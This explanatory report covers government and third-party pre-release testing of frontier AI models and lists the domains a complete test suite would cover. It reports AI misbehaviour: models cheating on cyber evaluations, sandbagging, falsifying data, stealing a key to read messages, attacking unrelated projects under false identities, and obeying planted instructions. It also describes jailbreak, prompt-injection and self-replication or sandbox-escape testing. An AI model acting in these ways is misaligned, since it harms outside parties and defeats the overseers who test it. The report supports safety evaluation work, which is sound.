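# Are government testers ready for the next generation of frontier AI models?

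## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what does being ready mean?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build them, and since early 2024 government staff have tested some of them before public release, which official documents call "pre-deployment evaluation". The testers check whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon, how it behaves when unsupervised, and whether a determined user can get past the developer's protections. The United States and the United Kingdom run the two main programmes.

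### The testers

The American tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations, chiefly of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign models and represents US interests against foreign regulation of American technology. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that CAISSI has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. A 2026 executive order now governs early government access to some models.

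The centre, now on its third name, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Its current name follows President Trump's September 2026 order that agencies replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella, 2026). NIST now writes "SI systems" instead of "AI systems".

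Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak protections, and studies wider effects such as persuasion. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress this weakness in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

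The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. That makes it a regulator, whereas CAISI and AISI work largely by consent. The EU, the US, the UK and seven other countries belong to an international network of testing institutes, which completed its first shared guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

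Third-party testers are organisations that are neither the developer nor a government. Irregular, a security company, has worked with AISI on cyber tests. METR, a non-profit, measures among other things how far a model could take over AI research. Testers' agreements with developers can be narrow. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement that covered only AI research and development. METR had some information from Anthropic and access through the API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. Its observations date from 23 September and came out on 9 November, after Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version.

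### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

State testing of frontier models goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to the UK government's chair's summary, a number of countries and the companies that build frontier models agreed there to state-led testing of the next generation before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that participants wanted tests both before and after release, and recognised a growing role for governments in ensuring that models developed in their own countries undergo outside evaluation. This focus on domestic models is slightly awkward for Britain, since most of the models AISI wants to examine come from American companies.

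Britain launched its institute at the summit and set it the first milestone of having an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly. That November they published their first joint results, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests and they compared their findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) highlighted the phrase "separate but complementary tests". OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* the same month.

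AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to its director, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*. The American centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These figures are hard to compare because one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and neither separates tests before release from tests after it.

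### One test from agreement to report

The long technical report on the Claude 3.5 Sonnet exercise (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) makes the sequence of testing easy to follow, and later practice shows the steps it doesn't cover.

Testing starts with an agreement. In May 2026 the American centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings.

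The developer then gives testers access to the model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI asked for two versions: the one meant for the public, and a "helpful only" one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to be able to fine-tune the model (train it further) and switch its safeguards on and off. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop users from using a model's dangerous capabilities. Testers want them removed at this stage because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. NIST says American developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

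The next step is a trial run. Before running the full tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, staff at the two institutes gave it a development set of tasks, checked the results by hand for faults in the set-up that might have held the model back, and adjusted the prompts and environments. The development tasks need to be separate from the test tasks, because tuning the set-up on the test tasks would inflate the score.

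Question sets take less time than other tests. For biology, US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. When questions are open-ended, another AI model usually marks the responses against answers or rubrics that human experts have prepared.

Agent tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions with software tools, take longer. At each step, the test software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action. The software executes that action inside an isolated virtual computer and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. The tools in 2024 were a command line, a Python interpreter, file-editing commands and, for cyber tasks, a program for taking compiled software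 apart. Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, which are trivial to score because the agent must find a specific piece of text hidden in a target system.

For tasks where a user could easily see whether an attempt had worked, the institutes used a measure called Pass@N, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in N attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The measure suits the study of misuse because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success.

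Small test sets produce noisy scores. US AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 public cyber challenges. It solved 13 (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The institutes calculated the standard error as the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks, which for 13 out of 40 is roughly 7 percentage points. The 2.5-point gap is therefore too small to show which model is better.

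Testers rely on experts as well as automatic scores. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how, in the joint test, scientists watched the model work to judge its strengths and limits, and machine-learning specialists tried to write jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Reviewers also read transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote and did, because a score can't show whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because a tool was broken.

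Finally, the testers report what they found. Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release on 22 October 2024, and the public report followed four weeks later. It opened with a disclaimer that nobody should take its results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release. AISI took the same view of its work in general, and considered the science too young for outside evaluations to certify that a model is safe. Inside the US government, experts from several agencies can take part in evaluations and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

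### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures the most a model can do. The hard part is elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, computing power and reduced safeguards. In US AISI's 2024 biology tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without tools scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables in research papers. With software for handling DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on the sequence questions. Testing it only without tools would have underestimated its ability on those questions.

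So a capability score is a lower bound, since a model that fails a task might succeed with a set-up the testers did not find. In 2024 AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. The most direct evidence on misuse comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without a model's help. These studies are slow, and AISI does not think they are practical for every danger.

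Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to do harm. For instance, AISI checks whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. Reassuring results from behaviour tests are weaker evidence than worrying ones, because a model that behaves well in a test may not behave the same way outside it.

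Safeguard tests measure how hard it is for a user to get past a model's protections and use the abilities they block. In 2024, US AISI got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public. The US and UK institutes later tested several versions of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect jailbreak attempts, before the company deployed them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The findings led to stronger defences, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

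A model's capabilities and its safeguards are separate properties. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Fable has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. One set of capability tests can cover both, but the safeguards need to be tested separately for each.

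### The conditions of readiness

If no test can certify a model as safe, readiness has to mean something more modest. A tester is ready if, on the day a developer hands over a new model, it can measure the main dangers properly and report the results in time to make a difference. This definition has eight conditions, each of which an informed outsider could check that day.

To be ready, testers first need coverage, meaning a finished test for every main route by which the model could cause severe harm. One good cyber test is not enough, because AISI found that performance varied greatly between cyber skills, so a low score on one does not show that the model is weak at the others.

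Testers need access weeks before release, to a version close enough to the final one for the results to apply to it. Such access isn't guaranteed. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the White House had asked companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days.

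The tester also needs specialists who are free that week, money to pay for outside help, and computing power. Tests normally cap an agent's token budget, which is how much text it may process and produce on a task, and AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability. A tester that can afford only a small token budget will measure less capability than a rich attacker would get from the same model.

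The tests must also be hard enough to challenge the model. Otherwise they reach saturation, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. The newest case is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Testers will therefore learn little from Zero Energy about how much stronger a later model is. A test is not ready for the next model if the best existing one already gets nearly everything right, so testers can check this condition in advance, at least roughly.

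Testers need results they can trust. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). A ready tester has ways to look for all three behaviours and time set aside to read transcripts.

Since the summer of 2026, being ready has in practice also meant being able to contain tests safely. AISI runs some cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to match what an attacker would have. On 28 July, its security team discovered that agents in one such test had acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating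 dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The last condition is that findings have to reach someone with authority over the release. Both sides should also know beforehand which findings would trigger which actions. Since 2024, AISI has aimed to define capability thresholds of this kind and to state in advance which test results would count as crossing them.

The weakest condition limits a tester's readiness, because strength in one does not make up for a lack of another. An average across the conditions would therefore be misleading. During its pause, AISI still had its staff and computing, but it could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on any model that arrived in those weeks. Similarly, an excellent test suite is no use without a model to run it on.

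### What must exist before the model does

Timing matters because running tests and building them take such different lengths of time. AISI's 2024 plan had tiers of testing, in which worrying or surprising results from quick tests trigger slower, deeper ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the Zero Energy test, which AISI expected to last for some time.

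| Work | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Manual elicitation and some expert red teaming (attempts to draw out harmful abilities or defeat safeguards) | One to two weeks |
| Full expert red teaming, sometimes with an uplift study | Several weeks |
| AISI's security work after the July 2026 incident, first phase | About two months |
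| Construction of the Zero Energy cyber range | Five months |

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and Mythos 5.2 followed ten weeks later, on 9 November. At that rate, testers must start work on a range that takes five months to build two models before the one it will test. They have to guess the abilities of a system that does not exist yet, and if they guess too low, as with Zero Energy, the range is out of date when it is first used. They also cannot recruit specialists, collect scores from human experts for comparison or secure a laboratory in the fortnight after a model arrives.

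AISI has responded with a form of preregistration. Its staff design the experiments, write the scoring rules and draft the format of the results before they have access to the model. They can then use the testing period for work that requires the model, such as finding the prompts and tools that suit it. The tiers also save time, but if a quick test misses a danger, nothing triggers the slower test that would have found it. AISI listed how often this happens as an open question.

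The day a model reaches the tester is arguably the wrong deadline for readiness, because the developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time by then. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access inside the company, where they would work continuously and publish at least every quarter. The argument seems right for dangers that come from a company's internal use of its models, because a pre-release test comes too late to catch them, however well prepared the tester is. It applies less to misuse by the public, which mostly cannot begin until the public has the model.

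## What would a complete pre-release test suite cover?

A complete suite would cover at least eight domains: cyber attack, chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, autonomous operation and replication, harmful behaviour such as sabotage, manipulation of people, the strength of safeguards, and the behaviour of groups of agents. Nobody has published a suite that handles all eight well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, is one of the broader recent attempts and combines the company's own tests with results from AISI, Irregular and other outside groups.

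The form of a test matters as much as its subject. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists six forms: automatically marked tasks, long written tasks such as drafting a laboratory protocol, agent tasks, attacks by human experts, uplift studies, and studies of how models affect their users. Exam questions can show in an afternoon that a model knows virology, but they can't show whether a beginner could produce a virus with its help, which takes months to find out.

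### Cyber attack

A cyber suite has to measure whether a model can find flaws in software, turn a flaw into a working attack (an exploit), carry out an attack with many steps, and avoid detection. Small self-contained tasks work well for testing flaw-finding and exploit-writing, but testing long attacks requires a cyber range or something like it. Older capture-the-flag sets no longer help much with the strongest models, and OpenAI has retired its own because of saturation.

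Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a harder test, FrontierCyber, whose 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a goal that testers can verify, such as changing a particular text message on a phone, but doesn't plant a flaw or say how to reach the goal. The model may have to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty. It compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of the set.

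| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

With this many challenges, the standard error on each total is only 2 to 3 percentage points, so the 23-point gap is far too large to be noise. Surprisingly, Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Human guesses about difficulty are evidently a poor guide to which challenges are hard for a model. The zero on Elite also deserves some caution, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each of seven challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

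Astra's successes included real zero-days. It found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran its own code with the server's privileges. It also took over the process that runs JavaScript in a common browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox (the barrier between web content and the rest of the computer), so the attack would not have fully compromised an ordinary installation.

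Irregular also ran ten long attack scenarios, called CyScenarioBench, and 22 smaller "Atomic" challenges. The average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% to 59%. Astra averaged 100% on the Atomic challenges in network attack and vulnerability research, so those can no longer measure further progress. In evasion, the third category, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did. They gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (helpers that work under the main agent), and supervised it without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that ran code outside a browser's sandbox, though on a build without some of the protections in the shipped product. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI also reports that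 Astra took less than 12 hours to gain unauthorized privileges on a hardened operating system. The targets and resources differed, so both findings can be true. But a government with only Irregular's results would have been less concerned than OpenAI, which rated the model's cyber ability "Critical", the top level of its own scale.

### Chemical and biological weapons

OpenAI separates the danger of a novice making a known biological threat with a model's help from that of an expert designing a new one. Testers usually measure the first danger with difficult questions that human experts have also answered. One set, written for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Human virologists averaged 22% on it and Astra scored 56%.

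Refusals make these scores hard to interpret. On 60 questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that published papers leave out, Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right ones. The expert baseline is 80%, so whether Astra beat it depends on how refusals are counted. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of this problem, and SecureBio had access to one for part of its work.

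To assess the danger from experts, OpenAI now uses four prediction tasks, most of them built on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicts which mutations will appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together. Astra did not reach the danger threshold on any of the four. This is reassuring only if the thresholds are set correctly, and OpenAI says most of them were difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and expert opinion, including a survey of 14 outside specialists for the three newest tasks.

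Chemical weapons get less attention than biological ones. OpenAI gives priority to biology because the possible harm is greater. It also uses its biology results as indicators for chemistry, which is a weak basis for judging a different science. Separate tests are feasible, since AISI has a private set of more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions.

None of these tests involves a person attempting a task, so testers also need an uplift study, which compares how people perform with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public one in a physical laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic,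 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

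Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, who had no AI models. The groups differed most on growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. However, for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

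The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their pooled estimate across tasks, made after seeing the data, is that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models used by beginners, but poor evidence about the models of late 2026 or about people who know how to get the most out of them.

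### Uplift studies and the 30-day window

A tester who received a model 30 days before its release could not finish a trial like this one in time, because the laboratory phase alone lasted 58 days. Ethical approval, recruitment, safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models came before that phase, and the results appeared almost six months after the last session. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the participants were still at work, and Hong and colleagues let the AI group use both.

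A shorter trial would make an effect harder to detect, because even fewer people would finish. More participants could make up for that, but the trial would have to be very large. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the usual formula gives a little over 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. That is four times the size of the largest such trial so far, and every participant would need a laboratory bench.

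Testers can get ethical approval, book a laboratory and keep a list of volunteers before they know which model they will test. The laboratory work itself takes weeks and is harder to shorten, so testers mostly use substitutes for it.

One substitute is to have people write a plan instead of carrying it out. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Anthropic ran a virology protocol trial on Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026, alongside expert red teaming and automated tests. Participants with that model averaged 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results.

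Protocol-writing trials tend to give more alarming results than the laboratory trial did. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because AISI's 4.7 is a ratio of odds and the laboratory trial's 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, and the models and tasks differed. Still, a model can give a beginner a good protocol without giving them the manual skill to carry it out or the ability to spot contaminated cells. A protocol-writing trial is therefore best treated as an early warning. If the new model doesn't help beginners write better protocols, it is unlikely to help them much in the laboratory.

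A second option is to measure partial progress. More people reach the early steps than the end, so a trial of two or three weeks that counts completed steps could detect a difference that a count of finishers would miss. But it would provide little evidence about the hardest stages.

Testers could also run one large trial each year and use quick tests in between. If a new model scores about the same on the quick tests as the model in the trial, the trial's result still roughly applies. If it scores much higher, the result no longer applies, and it is safer to assume the danger is real until a new trial is done. OpenAI already does something similar. Based on question sets, it treats Astra as able to help novices, but it says laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

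### AI research, autonomy and replication

Tests of automated AI research measure how much a model could speed up the development of its successors. Agent tasks suit this purpose because much of the research happens on a computer and has a measurable outcome. OpenAI tests models on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced staff hours or days to fix, and Astra scored 78%. In other tasks, the model must speed up code for OpenAI's own chips, improve the training of a small language model on a single processor, or design a complete recipe for further training an existing model. OpenAI concluded that Astra stayed below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

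Outsiders will struggle to check that conclusion, because the most realistic tasks come from inside the company. AISI has its own simplified research tasks, and METR tests for this too, but neither can easily recreate a frontier laboratory's code and hardware. The tasks also cover only part of research, such as fixing a known bug or beating a set target. A task with a fixed goal can't measure whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or notice which result matters.

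Replication tests measure whether a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running there. AISI's RepliBench splits this into obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model to the new computers, and staying there. Its tasks include passing banks' identity checks and buying time on a cloud service. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had success rates above 60%, according to AISI, though they were weaker at copying themselves and staying on the new computers.

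These are simplified exercises, and success at each stage doesn't show that a model could complete the whole sequence undetected. Testing the full sequence would be more convincing but more dangerous, since a fully realistic test would involve actual escape. SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI released in March 2026, tests whether agents can break out of their isolated environments, an early step that RepliBench leaves out.

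### Harmful behaviour and groups of agents

Evaluators test behaviour by giving an agent ordinary work and making a forbidden shortcut available. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of each answer in the surrounding infrastructure, where an agent could get it only by attacking a system outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted copy in 55% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

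The same model behaved worse in AISI's simulation, which gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra targeted unrelated open-source projects. In some runs it invented false identities, or made honest contributions first to win the developers' trust. When AISI explicitly said the internet was out of bounds, the number fell to 2 in 500. A tester who ran only the bait experiment would have concluded that Astra's restraint was close to perfect. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, so the rate in real settings could be higher or lower.

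A newer method tests models by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each write that turn while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. The situations come from daily use, so nobody had to invent them, but they cover only one company's engineers, and a model released to the public will get more unusual requests.

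Outside testers get less time for this work. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days with Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing window was short and Astra's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested.

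Tests of groups of agents are the least developed. Agents increasingly work alongside other agents, and a model that behaves well alone may pass on bad instructions or join a scheme when it works with others. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task during which it would come across a simulated message board, filled with messages urging it to leak private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. This tested only how a single agent responds to planted messages. OpenAI says that none of its measurements cover messages between agents working for the same user, although staff had noticed agents sending them.

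### Manipulation of people

Persuasion can't be scored against an answer key, because the test is whether people change their minds. The right way to measure it is to have people talk to a model and compare them with a control group. AISI published large-scale experiments of this kind on conversational AI in *Science* in December 2025, and its trends report shows that models are becoming more persuasive. In June 2026, AISI added RealityTest, which checks whether a system identifies itself as an AI when asked, in text and speech and in five languages.

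It isn't clear how testers would turn such results into a release decision. A small shift in opinion, multiplied over millions of users, could matter a great deal or cancel out. OpenAI rates its models for severe risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not manipulation. It does test for emotional reliance, using simulated users in long conversations. Simulated users are quick and cheap, but they have no real opinions or attachments for a model to exploit.

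### Strength of safeguards

Testing a model's safeguards requires someone to attack them. AISI measures their strength by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. By late 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested. Of two models released six months apart, one took 10 minutes to jailbreak with a publicly known attack, while the other took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both times are for biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. AISI often found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to break.

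More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. AISI found that general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

The hours an expert needs to break a defence can be a misleading measure of its strength once somebody automates the attack, because the next attacker may need only some computing time to break a defence that once took an expert a working day. In February 2026, AISI described a technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

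A complete suite would also cover repeated attacks. Prompt injection is an attack in which hidden instructions, for example on a web page, hijack an agent that reads them. In OpenAI's automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would still get through about 3% of the time. Gray Swan, a security company, used attacks it had collected in public competitions and estimated that an attacker with 15 tries would get through 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for Sol. The 8.5% figure is more relevant to a company that runs agents all day.

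The table puts the eight domains side by side.

| Domain | What testers measure | Most suitable form | Recent result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Finding flaws, writing exploits, long attacks, evasion | Agent tasks on real systems; cyber ranges | GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (Irregular) | Few very hard targets |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Knowledge, troubleshooting, design, help to novices | Question sets, backed by uplift studies | 5.2% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, 6.6% without (Hong and colleagues) | Trials with current models; separate chemical tests |
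| Automated AI research | Debugging, training and improving models | Long agent tasks | Astra scored 78% on 41 real research bugs (OpenAI) | Independent tests; choice of research questions |
| Autonomy and replication | Getting money, computing and weights; staying in place | Agent tasks | Two models passed 60% on RepliBench tasks in 2025 (AISI) | The whole sequence, undetected |
| Harmful behaviour | Sabotage, deception, exceeding instructions | Simulated work; replays of real work | Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 simulations (OpenAI) | Situations nobody has simulated |
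| Manipulation | Changes in people's beliefs and attachments | Experiments with human participants | Persuasive ability is rising (AISI) | A fast test; an agreed threshold |
| Safeguards | Effort needed to get past them | Expert and automated attack | 10 minutes for one model, over seven hours for another (AISI) | Dangers other than biology |
| Groups of agents | Collusion, spread of bad instructions | Simulations with several agents | Astra followed no instructions from a planted message board (OpenAI) | Agents working for the same user |

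### How the suite compares with official lists

The EU's Code of Practice, which turns the AI Act's duties for the most capable models into concrete commitments, names four systemic risks. These are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The eight domains touch all four, but the table has no test for radiological or nuclear weapons. AI research, replication, harmful behaviour and groups of agents belong under loss of control, while safeguards are a defence against the other three risks. The table also doesn't cover hallucination, discriminatory bias or the ability to control physical systems such as robots, all of which are in the Code's longer list of model characteristics.

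The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the science, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Systemic" has a different meaning here and includes effects on society such as job losses. No test on an unreleased model could measure those effects, so systemic risks would have to be assessed by other methods even if the pre-release suite were perfect.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well existing benchmarks cover the EU's list. They gathered 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. Human experts annotated a sample of 597 questions to check the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the experts scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

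More than half of the questions related to hallucination. Only 31 tested offensive cyber skills, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 tested autonomy. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication, AI research or collusion between AI systems.

Those zeros look worse than they are because Prandi and colleagues chose general benchmarks, such as the exam-style MMLU and a set on social bias, and included no specialist tests of dangerous capabilities. Months before their paper came out, AISI had published RepliBench, which tests one of the missing abilities. Their figure of 88% coverage for harmful manipulation looks better than it is, because it counts questions on hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test manipulation directly. The study does show that a developer can't meet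 the EU's list by reporting scores on popular benchmarks. A regulator who wants evidence on loss of control has to ask specifically for agent tasks and simulations.

### Why no suite can be complete

A test suite that filled every gap in the table would still miss problems that nobody had thought to look for. Testers often think of a problem because it has already happened, and in three cases they learned something from incidents that their planned tests had not shown them. AISI wrote its supply-chain simulation after models had attacked real open-source projects. OpenAI built its bait experiment after a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", which its August 2026 Risk Report attributes to uncertainty after incidents during cyber evaluations.

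Dangers can also arise from combining capabilities in different domains. Eight domains make 28 pairs, and few tests cover any of them. In the case of coding and biology, some developers restrict access to their specialised biological AI tools, but a good coding agent may be able to rebuild a tool from the published paper. SecureBio tested this on six tasks with a helpful-only version of Astra, and the rebuilt tools reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% with Sol. AISI ran a similar study in October 2026 to see how such rebuilding affects access controls. If separate teams test cyber and biology, they could easily miss this risk.

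A model's abilities also keep growing after release as people build better tools around it, and pre-release tests can't include tools that don't exist yet. AISI found that in late 2024, the best outside agent software raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with a basic set-up.

One reply is that tests were never meant to show on their own that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, and test results are only part of its evidence. The author starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not enable a serious cyber attack", and breaks it into smaller claims until each is supported by something a reader can check. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do harm, and an example that relies on safeguards instead. The first argument plainly no longer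 works for Astra's cyber skills, so the safety case would depend entirely on the safeguards and on evidence that attackers can't get past them.

A safety case doesn't reveal unknown dangers either. But unlike a list of good scores, it makes explicit the assumption that the testers have thought of every serious route to harm, so critics can challenge that assumption directly.

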